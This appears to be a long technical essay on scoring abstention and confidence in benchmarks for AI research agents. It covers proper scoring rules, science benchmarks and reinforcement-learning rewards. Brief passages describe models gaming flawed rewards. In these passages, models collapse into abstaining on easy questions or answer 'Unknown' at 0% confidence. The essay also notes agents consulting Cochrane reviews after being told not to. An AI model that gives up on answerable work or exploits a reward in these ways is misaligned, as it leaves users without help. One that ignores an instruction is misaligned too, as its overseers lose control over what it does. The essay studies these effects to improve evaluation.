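Under the last rule, an agent that is 70% sure does best by claiming certainty. Accuracy isn't a proper scoring rule either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a spam filter that assigns every message an 80% chance of being spam. If 80% of messages are spam, this filter is as accurate as one that assigns 95% to obvious spam and 30% to likely real mail, but its probabilities are far less informative.

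### A proper score as an average of penalties

A proper score applies a penalty for wrong answers at every threshold t at once. This is easiest to derive with the scale in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, where a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of q − t.

Suppose the agent states confidence p, and the evaluator treats it as answering at every target up to p and abstaining at every higher one. Averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives:

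$$\text{right: } \int_0^p (1-t)\,dt = p - \frac{p^2}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^p t\,dt = -\frac{p^2}{2}$$

With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both results fit a single formula:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\,y - (p-y)^2\,\right]$$

The squared term is the Brier score, so the average over all targets is (correctness − Brier score) / 2.

This also explains why an agent scores best on average by reporting its true confidence. Answering gains points on average at targets below q and loses them at targets above q. An agent that is 70% sure but claims 90% also answers at targets between 70% and 90%, where it should expect to lose points, and this lowers its average score by 0.02. If it claims 50%, it abstains at targets between 50% and 70%, where it could expect to gain points, and this also lowers its average score by 0.02.

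The argument doesn't depend on weighting all targets equally. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the resulting scoring rule is strictly proper for any weighting that gives some weight to every part of the range. Conversely, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that threshold penalties can generate every confidence reward in a broad class where misreporting confidence doesn't raise the expected reward.

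The logarithmic score corresponds to weighting each target t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a target of 99% gets about 25 times as much weight as a target of 50%. It therefore suits settings where the difference between 95% and 99.9% matters. Choosing a proper score also means choosing which targets matter most, even though no penalty appears in its formula.

For the same reason, the scale of the scores matters when averaging over targets, although it made no difference at a single target. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points instead of t, an answer given with confidence p scores an average of p if right and p + ln(1 − p) if wrong. Reporting true confidence is still optimal, but a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points instead of 0.49. *BAS* (2026) proposes a score based on such an average of answer-or-abstain decisions and proves that truthful confidence maximises it.

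### When to ask for a probability and when for a decision

A probability is more useful than a decision to answer or abstain when several people use the same result for different purposes. A chemist choosing which of 50 compounds to test can rank them by confidence, while a colleague planning an expensive trial can apply a 95% cut-off to the same list. The evaluator also has to run the agent only once to calculate its score for any penalty on wrong answers.

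Asking an agent for a decision is better than asking for a probability when nobody will be there to apply the cut-off. For example, an agent that finds a damaged file halfway through a run has to continue or stop, and a confidence of 60% in its final report comes too late. Unlike a probability, a decision also shows whether the agent acts on its doubts. An evaluator who asks for decisions should state the target, or at least fix it before seeing the results.

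Asking an agent for both a confidence and a decision about whether to answer lets an evaluator tell two failures apart. If the agent states 60% confidence and answers at a 90% target, its confidence may be accurate, but it isn't using it to decide when to answer. If it states 99% and is wrong half the time, it is following the rule but is overconfident. Software can fix the first failure by withholding answers below the target. It can fix the second by rescaling the confidences, but only if the rescaled values still separate right answers from wrong ones.

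Calibration error alone is not enough to evaluate a model. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, and so has zero calibration error. It still fills a report with false statements, and a reader who ignores the confidence figures will believe them. A model that is always right but gives 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error, though its answers never mislead anyone about the facts.

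### Who sets the penalty

Benchmark designers can't know how serious an error will be for each user, and a penalty chosen for drug trials would be absurd for brainstorming. Ravikumar suggests publishing results over a range of penalties so that readers can look up the ranking at the penalty that fits their own use.

The confidence threshold p*, calculated from a rule's three rewards as in the lab example, is enough to describe the rule. Two rules with the same threshold rank agents identically, provided that a right answer earns the most and a wrong answer earns no more than an abstention. Sweeping p* from 0 towards 1 therefore covers every rule of this kind.

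Ravikumar applied two penalties for wrong answers to published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1, below Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, although it had answered fewer than 6% of the questions correctly.

This method rescores old answers under new penalties, so it shows how each model's existing level of caution would fare. It can't show whether a model would have been more careful if it had known the penalty. To test that, the evaluator has to ask the questions again at each target, which is quick for trivia questions but not for research tasks that take an agent hours.

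### Agents that never answer

In Ravikumar's comparison, an imaginary model that always abstains beats all eight real ones at both penalties. An agent beats constant abstention exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above p*. The best of the eight, o1-preview, was right on 47% of its attempts, so a user who needs at least 50% would have been better off without any of them. The score correctly indicates whether to use a model, but it gives little information about what the model can do. A sweep over penalties provides that information by showing the penalty at which each model stops being useful.

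A model that always abstains can score well on a test if most of the questions are unanswerable. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline unpredictable questions and planned to score it by the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones. He set a target of +42 in advance. The test turned out to have 216 unanswerable questions and 72 answerable ones, so a model that declined everything would be right on 75% and wrong on 25%, for a score of +50, which is above his target.

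Aggarwal replaced that measure with Youden's J, the share of unanswerable questions the agent declines minus the share of answerable ones it declines. The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions therefore no longer affects the score. An agent that declines everything scores 100% − 100% = 0, and one that answers everything also scores 0.

Even J can mislead if the answerable and unanswerable questions differ in some superficial way. In Aggarwal's test, every unanswerable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did, so a rule that declined every question containing that word would have had a perfect J. He therefore built a second test that included answerable questions about the future and unanswerable ones about the present. The trained model still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions when he used a prompt similar to those in training. Evaluators should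 publish the scores that a few such crude strategies would get next to the agents' results, since these scores take almost no work to calculate.

### Penalties that discourage hard problems

If errors lose points and abstentions don't, an agent can protect its score by attempting only easy tasks. Suppose one agent answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while another answers only the 30 easiest and gets them all right. With one point for each correct answer, the second agent scores higher once the penalty exceeds 0.75 points per error, even though it has shown no ability on the other 70 questions.

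Preferring the second agent may be reasonable for a user who can't check answers. But a high penalty is a mistake when answers are easy to check and a success is valuable. In the search through Erdős's problems, only 13 of 200 graded solutions were right and answered the intended question. Their total score is positive only if the penalty is below 13/187, or about 0.07. A benchmark for such work should set a target of a few per cent rather than 50% or 90%.

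An overly cautious agent also scores lower under a penalty rule, because each needless abstention gives up a point it could have earned. This loss is easy to overlook in a total score, but NIBench counts overcautious judgements separately. Its count shows that GPT-6 Astra withheld twice as many supportable conclusions as Claude Opus 5.5. Ravikumar also recommends reporting abstention rates by type of problem, since an agent may abstain mainly where the research is hardest.

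Penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If a key were wrong that often, an agent that was always right would average 0.94 points per question without a penalty but 0.35 at the 90% target, because it would lose 9 points on each faulty question. Evaluators who want to use a high target therefore have to check their keys first.

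### Reports with many claims

All these rules assume one question with one answer, but a research agent may return a report with dozens of claims. Kalai and colleagues (2025) count a long response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they note that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. The strict rule quickly becomes impractical as the number of claims grows. If a report makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 36%. At a 75% target, the agent should withhold the entire report, even though each claim is well above the target.

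Scoring each claim separately lets the agent raise its average score by padding the report with trivial claims. If a report has five central claims that are each 60% likely to be right and 45 trivial ones that are each 99% likely, the average is about 95%. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to weight claims by importance, which requires judging what the report is for.

Errors in a report also tend to occur together. If an agent mislabels two groups of patients at the start, every comparison between them may be wrong. If each of 20 claims has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right could be anywhere from zero to 95%, depending on how the errors overlap. A reader can't calculate that chance from the individual figures, so the agent also has to state its confidence in the shared steps, such as the choice of data and the labelling of groups.

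Ravikumar leaves the scoring of abstention in long reports as an open problem. NIBench avoids part of it by fixing twelve claims for each study in advance and requiring a verdict on every one. This prevents padding and lets the evaluator set a penalty for each mistake. Before the agent starts, a scientist can do the same by listing the conclusions that matter. The list won't cover unexpected findings, so an evaluator would still have to decide afterwards how heavily to penalize mistakes about them.

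## How science benchmarks score a non-answer

Most benchmarks use the simplest of these rules, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential evaluations from four popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields. They also include SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software. An agent scores zero on a SWE-bench problem whether it submits a broken patch or reports that it couldn't find the fault.

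The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors scores 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way scores 3 or 4. Kalai and colleagues infer that an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing invented facts, though they did not measure how the grader treats such replies. They also point out that language models sometimes grade long wrong answers as correct, which further favors guessing.

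SWE-bench is the only one of the ten that resembles an agent's work, and none of them involves analysing scientific data. Benchmarks built for science vary more.

### BioMysteryBench

Vals AI scores BioMysteryBench the same way. An answer the judge fully accepts earns 1, and wrong answers, failed runs and refusals earn 0. On 5 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%.

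GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 tied at 79.3%, each with 56 failures, which implies 270 attempts. If one of them had abstained in 30 of its failures and the other had given a wrong answer in all 56, they would still have tied, because abstentions and wrong answers both count as failures. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the first would score 0.70 and the second 0.59. Long research tasks can have the same problem. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had missed a target, and the submission still failed.

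Vals AI publishes how failed attempts end, separately from the score. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorts each failure by type. Most ended in a confidently wrong answer, though OpenAI's models were somewhat more likely than others to remain uncertain or stop without a definite answer. The judge is also an OpenAI model, so the comparison is worth repeating with a different judge.

The judge reads only the final message. This is the right text for deciding whether a scientist would be misled, because it is usually all the scientist sees. But the judge can't tell from it whether the agent found contrary evidence during the run and left it out.

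The judge also classifies only failed attempts, so its results can't show whether an agent hedges more often when it is wrong. If an agent hedges on 20% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, its hedges don't help a reader decide which answers to check. Classifying successful attempts the same way would allow this comparison with little extra work.

### Safety refusals

Vals AI counts a task as a failure when a biology filter blocks it. This makes sense if the score is meant to predict whether a biologist using the model today will get a result, but less sense if it is meant to measure whether the model can do the analysis or recognises what it can't do.

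Suppose an agent is given 100 solvable tasks and a filter blocks 20 of them. Of the other 80, it gets 64 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 8. Its binary score is 64%, but it solved 80% of the tasks it could attempt. If the evaluator counts the filter's refusals as abstentions, the agent's abstention rate is 28%, although it abstained on only 10% of the tasks it could attempt. In a test that withdraws the evidence from some tasks, an agent could get credit for noticing the missing data when its filter had only blocked the topic.

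The scientist's next step also differs. After a refusal, they can ask the provider for access or try another model, while after an abstention they may need more data. A provider can also change its filter without changing the model, which would change any score that combines refusals and abstentions. Evaluators can measure refusals in a separate test, as BioSecBench-Refusal does for biology.

### Multiple choice with an opt-out

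Some benchmarks let the agent decline by choosing an answer option. LAB-Bench (Laurent et al., 2024) has multiple-choice questions on practical biology tasks such as reading papers, interpreting figures and working with protocols. Each question includes an option for insufficient information. Laurent and colleagues report accuracy over all questions, coverage (the share of questions the model attempted) and precision (the share of attempted questions it got right).

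These three figures together are more informative than accuracy alone. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, while another answers 60 and gets 48 right. The first has higher accuracy (54% compared with 48%) but lower precision (60% compared with 80%). Readers can also use the figures to calculate a score for any penalty on errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, the first model scores 18 and the second 36.

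BixBench gives agents real biological datasets and compares their conclusions with an expert's. It has three scoring modes: free-form answers, multiple choice with an "insufficient information" option, and multiple choice without it. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* that their data-analysis agent scored 48.8% on free-form answers, 55.1% on multiple choice with the option and 64.4% without it. In earlier results, GPT-4o also scored lower on multiple choice with the option (21%) than without it (33%).

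Scores are lower when agents can opt out of answering, because opting out earns nothing. A developer who wanted a higher score would train the agent never to opt out.

The gap of 9.3 points may reflect a second model's choices as well as the agent's caution. The agent wrote a free-form answer, and the second model picked the closest option without seeing the analysis. If the agent reported 42.5% and no option was close, the second model might have chosen "insufficient information" even though the agent was certain.

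The gap also doesn't show how often the second model opted out. If its other choices stayed the same and its forced choices were always right, it opted out on 9.3% of questions and was right on 61% of the rest. If the forced choices were right only a quarter of the time, it opted out on 37% and was right on 88% of the rest. Publishing the coverage would show which of these very different systems it was.

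Multiple choice also marks some wrong results as correct. Assuming every correct free-form answer led to the correct option, about 30% of incorrect free-form answers did too when the agent could not opt out. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. Newer agents have largely saturated BixBench, so it is now useful mainly for studying how these modes affect scoring.

### Calibration error and the net score

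Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence but is right 15% of the time has a calibration error of 75%. In mid-2025, most models had a calibration error above 70%, and all reported accuracies were below 30%.

Calibration error can fall without any change in how the model handles doubt. If the same model learns to answer 60% of the questions correctly and still states 90% confidence every time, its calibration error drops to 30%, but its stated confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. Falling calibration errors on this exam may therefore partly reflect better knowledge. The accuracy score still gives no credit for abstaining.

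*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does penalize errors, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including science and health. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions neither add nor subtract points. A wrong answer therefore carries the penalty of 1 described in the previous section, so it makes sense to answer when confidence is above 50%.

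When AA-Omniscience launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is larger than the rise from 13 to 67.

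Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means it got about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% were partial answers or abstentions. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model, these rounded figures give a rate of about 57% (12 out of 21), so its wrong answers outnumbered its partial answers and abstentions combined.

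At a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a 90% target, the same responses would score −29, and the model would have scored higher by answering nothing. It might have been more careful if the question had included that penalty.

The hallucination rate has the opposite weakness. A model that never answers has a perfect rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model that answers only 5% of questions correctly and has a rate of 8% gets 7.6% of all questions wrong, for a net score of −2.6.

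AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, so its ranking may not carry over to an agent that analyses data or searches the literature.

### Unsolved questions

All these benchmarks need an answer key. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) instead consists of 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions in 12 fields, taken from research papers, trial registries and official lists of research priorities. The agent has ten search tools, including an index of papers and a register of clinical trials, and can use them for up to ten rounds before it answers.

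Jeong first had to establish that the questions were open. A language model given only the source's description of the problem never labelled a question as answered. A judge that read follow-up papers and trial records instead changed the label for 56.5% of a sample of 200 questions. The judge found no answered questions among the 657 hardest, but it could have missed an answer that appeared only in a guideline or a narrative review.

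Each question has a checklist of five to eight criteria instead of an answer key. A language model writes the checklist once. The criteria include facts to mention, claims to support with evidence, uncertainties to acknowledge, and things to avoid, such as presenting an open question as settled. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and a judge marks it as met, partly met or not met. The score is the weighted average of these marks, and 0.5 or more counts as solving the question.

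One benchmark question is whether treatments that target the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The table applies the question's published checklist to three invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Bare "I don't know" | States only the gaps | Claims a proven treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions better sleep or certain sleep drugs as candidates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
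| Mentions the protein AQP4 as a target | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Acknowledges that no such therapy has entered Alzheimer's trials | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Acknowledges that better clearance may not be enough | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cites real preclinical evidence | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Does not claim that a treatment is proven | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Does not invent trial results or citations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score (points out of 18) | | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

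The bare abstention fails and the answer that explains what is missing passes, as they should on a benchmark for open questions. But the third answer, a serious confident error, also just reaches the pass mark. Jeong designed the checklist so that a higher score would never reward confabulation, and the third answer does lose points for claiming a proven treatment, but it makes up for them with facts and citations. Failing any answer that does the most important thing to avoid, regardless of its other points, would fix this.

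The checklists made grading more consistent. The correlation between two language-model judges rose from 0.35 with general quality ratings to 0.82 with the checklists. No medical experts have yet checked the judges' verdicts.

Jeong then selected the 423 questions that three open-weight models all failed. GPT-5.5 solved 60% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 38% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 29%. The selection was unstable, because a second run with the same settings changed the outcome for almost half of the borderline questions. On the questions that both runs selected, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro still ranked in the same order.

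### Citations and abandoned tools in OpenBioRQ

Jeong also checked 4,863 citations by the three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Only 0.7% pointed to a record that doesn't exist. Of those that led to a real paper, 15.9% didn't support the claim. One model reported that an mRNA vaccine was about 91% effective, which is roughly correct, but linked to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

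The 15.9% figure comes from using GLM-5.1 as the judge. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 10.6%, and non-experts who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the language models did. But GLM-5.1 found full support for only 37% of the citations and partial support for the rest of those it didn't reject. Both judges mostly read only titles and abstracts. The audit didn't cover any of the leading commercial models.

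Wrong citations had no detectable link to whether the checklist judge rated an answer as well supported. The judge receives the answer and the tool calls but doesn't compare each cited paper with the claim it is cited for, so an agent can pass the question with citations that don't support its claims. Citation accuracy therefore needs a separate score.

On a set of 525 questions from research-priority lists, GLM-5.1 used no tools in 65% of its runs, DeepSeek-V4 in 62%, and Qwen3.6 in 22%. In those runs, the agents either declined or answered from memory. An agent that declines without searching may be right that the question is open, but it hasn't checked whether someone has answered it since its training data ended. A benchmark should give such an abstention less credit than one that follows a search.

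Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage. That holds for GLM-5.1, which solved 27% of the 657 hard questions with tools and 31% without. But GPT-5.5 solved 67% with tools and 61% without. Jeong dismisses differences of this size because the confidence intervals overlap. With 657 questions, though, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, only about one time in 40, so the tools probably helped GPT-5.5 a little.

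### Scoring a conclusion fact by fact

SciConBench tests whether agents can reach the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which are careful expert summaries of medical evidence. Its 9,210 questions use these conclusions as reference answers (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*). A grading system splits both the agent's text and the reference answer into single facts. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that are correct, recall is the share of the reference's facts that the agent covers, and F1 combines the two.

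The best of eight models and agents reached an F1 of 0.337. Jung identifies it in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* as OpenAI's o3-deep-research, so the result may not describe the newest agents. Agents looked for the Cochrane reviews even when told not to, so the researchers blocked those pages, and every system's score fell.

A bare abstention scores zero, because it covers no facts. A careful statement that the evidence is too weak can earn credit if the reference contains it. But F1 also encourages guessing. If each correct claim matches one fact in the reference, then

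$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{C + R}$$

where M is the number of matches, C the number of claims the agent makes and R the number of facts in the reference. One more claim adds 1 to the denominator and, with probability q, 1 to M. This raises the expected score when q is greater than M/(C + R), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.337, the agent gains by adding any claim with more than about a 17% chance of being right. That is a very low threshold for medical advice.

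Jung also reports a more direct measure of harm, the share of conclusions with at least one claim that contradicts the review. That share was 50.8% for OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, and 56.3% for Google AI Overview, even though both could access the reviews. Abstaining can't worsen this figure, so publishing it next to F1 would reveal padding.

### The benchmarks compared

The table shows what each outcome earns. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error separately, so it doesn't affect the points.

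| Benchmark | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BioMysteryBench (Vals AI) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BixBench with opt-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | not separated |
| LAB-Bench | 1 | 0, and lowers precision | 0, and lowers coverage | not separated |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenBioRQ | no key | loses checklist points | fails if bare, can pass if informative | same as a bare abstention |
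| SciConBench | raises F1 | lowers F1 | 0 if bare | 0 |

Of these benchmarks, only AA-Omniscience scores a wrong answer lower than no answer, and it doesn't involve research work. None of them scores safety refusals as a separate category.

### Faulty answer keys

When errors lose points, a faulty key also changes how sure an agent has to be before it answers. Suppose a key marks a share e of right answers as wrong. An answer that is right with probability q is then marked right with probability q(1 − e). If the key never accepts a wrong answer, the agent should answer at target t only when

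$$q > \frac{t}{1-e}$$

If 5% of right answers are marked wrong, an agent that is 93% sure has an 88.35% chance of getting the point. With a 90% target, it should therefore abstain, even though 93% meets the stated rule. If it follows the rule and answers, it loses 0.165 points on average. The table shows how confident it needs to be before answering.

| Stated target | 2% of right answers marked wrong | 5% | 10% |
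|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 53% | 56% |
| 75% | 77% | 79% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | never worth answering |
| 95% | 97% | never worth answering | never worth answering |

Answer keys that accept some wrong answers matter much less at high targets. If a key accepts 5% of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, the confidence needed at a 90% target falls only to 89.5%, because an agent that confident is seldom wrong.

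Faulty answer keys are common enough to matter. Zhang and Li checked 22 BAISBench questions against the data and found that the data did not support the key for four of them. Jeong found that about 74% of the citations in OpenBioRQ's model-written reference answers did not support the claims they were cited for, and so did not use those answers as a key.

Wrong answer keys may become a bigger problem as agents become more capable than the people who write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 right. Several of those 49 answers were first marked wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. If three answers were affected, correcting the key would raise accuracy from 92% to 98%, and the score at a 90% target from 0.20 to 0.80.

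An answer key can also give only one of several defensible answers. BixBench takes its answers from the conclusions of individual scientists, and Anthropic points out that reasonable choices of method can lead to different conclusions in noisy data. For example, a 2011 study found that a genetic variant predicted how patients respond to the diabetes drug metformin. Another study found no effect a year later, and a pooled analysis then found a smaller effect. BioMysteryBench avoids this problem by asking about facts that experimenters controlled or confirmed separately, such as which gene they knocked down. However, it therefore leaves out questions where the right conclusion is a matter of judgement.

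Before applying a high penalty, evaluators should have experts re-examine the questions where strong agents agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. Some of these answers will be mistakes the agents share, so agreement alone does not justify changing the key.

### Proposals for reform

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. This shows whether an agent adapts to the stakes, but it requires a new run for each confidence target. That would be affordable for BioMysteryBench. At Vals AI's figure of $2.95 per attempt for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one run of 270 attempts would cost about $800, and runs at four targets would cost about $3,200. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their experiment with trivia questions. Research tasks that take days would cost far more.

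Ravikumar proposes rescoring existing answers over a range of penalties. This takes almost no extra work, but it requires separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions, which many benchmarks don't publish. Adding an opt-out is also easy, but it reminds the agent that the data may be insufficient, which a scientist's request usually doesn't do.

Overall rankings can also give more weight to a penalty-based test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes AA-Omniscience among the nine evaluations in its main index. This partly achieves what Kalai and colleagues wanted, but AA-Omniscience's fixed 50% confidence target is too low for expensive experiments and too high for screening many cheap candidates.

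For long reports, withholding all credit for a material error may work better than deducting points. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A scientific version would need experts to define in advance which errors are material, since a wrong running time and a wrong drug effect shouldn't count the same.

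Most of these proposals can be combined. They all depend on better records of how each attempt ended, so the most useful first step is to publish the outcomes separately. The table shows an invented example with 80 answerable tasks and 20 from which the evaluator removed the evidence.

| Outcome | Answerable tasks | Unanswerable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 52 | – |
| Wrong answer | 12 | 9 |
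| Abstention | 8 | 9 |
| Safety refusal | 6 | 2 |
| Unfinished | 2 | 0 |

Binary scoring would give only the share of answerable tasks the agent solved, 65%. In the full counts, 21 of its 73 answers (29%) were wrong. Excluding refusals, it abstained on half of the unanswerable tasks and needlessly on 11% of the answerable ones. It scores 0.31 per task with a penalty of 1 per error and −0.11 with a penalty of 3, so someone who needs 75% reliability shouldn't use its answers unchecked.

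A minimal report should also give the scoring rule and whether the agent knew it, the number of tasks and repeated runs, and the scores of an agent that always answers and one that always abstains. It should include an estimate of how often the answer key is wrong, the name of the judge, and whether the judge read the final message or the whole trajectory. If agents state their confidence, the report should list it with the outcome for every task, so that others can calculate calibration and discrimination, or rescore the results when someone finds an error in the key.

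## What happens when abstention is rewarded or built in

A scoring rule changes an agent's behaviour only if a developer trains the agent on it or builds it into the surrounding software. Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If only right answers are rewarded, training does not favour abstaining over guessing. Some researchers have changed this reward, while others have left the model unchanged and modified its search tool or the software that decides what to report.

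### Paying a search agent to abstain

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia and answer questions that each need facts from more than one article. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reward for abstaining depends on the question.

To set that reward, the researchers first estimated how often the agent got each training question right when it could not abstain. Call this share p, with anything below 5% counted as 5%. Abstaining on the question then earns

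$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where γ, the "courage" factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that the researchers choose. A lower γ makes abstaining less attractive. At γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.10 on a question that the agent gets right 60% of the time, and 0.45 on one that it almost never gets right. During training, the software also compares how often the agent abstains with the rate expected from these estimates. If it abstains too often, the reward for abstaining falls, and if it abstains too rarely, the reward rises.

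The table compares this method with a fixed reward for abstaining. The last column gives the average score per question with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 1% | 0.12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 49% | 27% | 24% | 0.22 |
| Question-dependent, γ = 0.2 | 53% | 28% | 19% | 0.25 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 44% | 14% | 42% | 0.30 |
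| Question-dependent, γ = 1 | 46% | 16% | 38% | 0.30 |

With the question-dependent reward at γ = 0.2, the setting the researchers prefer, the agent gives 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones. A fixed reward of 0.2 prevents about as many wrong answers but gives six fewer right ones. At more cautious settings, the question-dependent reward has no clear advantage over a fixed one. No version is right on more than about 75% of the questions it answers, so none would suit a scientist who needs 90% accuracy.

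The reward can also encourage guesses that are probably wrong. Suppose the agent usually solves a question, but this time its searches find nothing useful and it is only 20% sure of its answer. Abstaining earns 0.10 and guessing earns 0.20 on average, so the reward favours a guess, even though a wrong answer is no less harmful on a question the agent usually solves.

### How abstaining can take over

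Zhang and colleagues first trained their agent to search by having it imitate 5,000 worked examples. When they skipped this stage, a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining made the agent abstain on 99.9% of questions and get none right. Early in training, it probably answered correctly so rarely that abstaining earned more reward, and once it stopped answering, it had no correct answers to learn from. The question-dependent reward prevented this. At γ = 0.2, the agent got 46% right and abstained on 25%.

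*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also stop answering questions it can answer correctly. The researchers trained a small model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with a penalty for wrong answers and a reward of zero for abstaining. On 500 easy questions that the model got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. The probability stayed at 100% when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so failures on those questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

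A model that rarely answers is hard to train to answer again, because the reward has little effect on its tendency to answer. If the model answers with probability a, that effect is proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor weakens that term too. In a single run with a larger model, answering did recover after more than 6,000 steps.

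The collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, and Che and colleagues chose questions for which this was true. The collapse is less likely when an agent is already right most of the time, but hard research tasks with a high penalty for errors would easily meet the condition.

Many training algorithms also divide the rewards for a group of attempts by their spread, which can cancel the penalty a developer chose for wrong answers. If only one attempt in the group gives an answer, a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The agent then learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, when the developer wanted 90%. Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training and state its confidence, and withholding low-confidence answers only when people use it.

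### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models this way. Their reward subtracts the Brier score from correctness. With stated confidence p, and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (p - y)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability q and the model states q as its confidence, the model's expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model gains by finding better answers as well as by stating its confidence truthfully.

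The correctness term is essential, because a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that a small model trained on the Brier score alone ended with almost no right answers. Doubling the Brier term is also risky. A calibrated model with probability q of being right then has an expected reward of q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below 50%, while a wrong answer at 0% confidence gets zero. On a set of questions with some sources removed, accuracy with the doubled term was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone. Models trained with such faulty rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" at 0% confidence. They had learned to give up on questions they could sometimes answer, which is easy to mistake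 for honest abstention.

Even Damani and colleagues' reward gives agents little incentive to try harder on very hard questions, because raising the chance of success from 2% to 10% increases the expected reward by only about 0.01. Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward for search agents in which any right answer earns at least 1 and any wrong answer at most 0. This reward cut calibration error by up to 68% while keeping accuracy competitive, and the improvement held when agents moved from a stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

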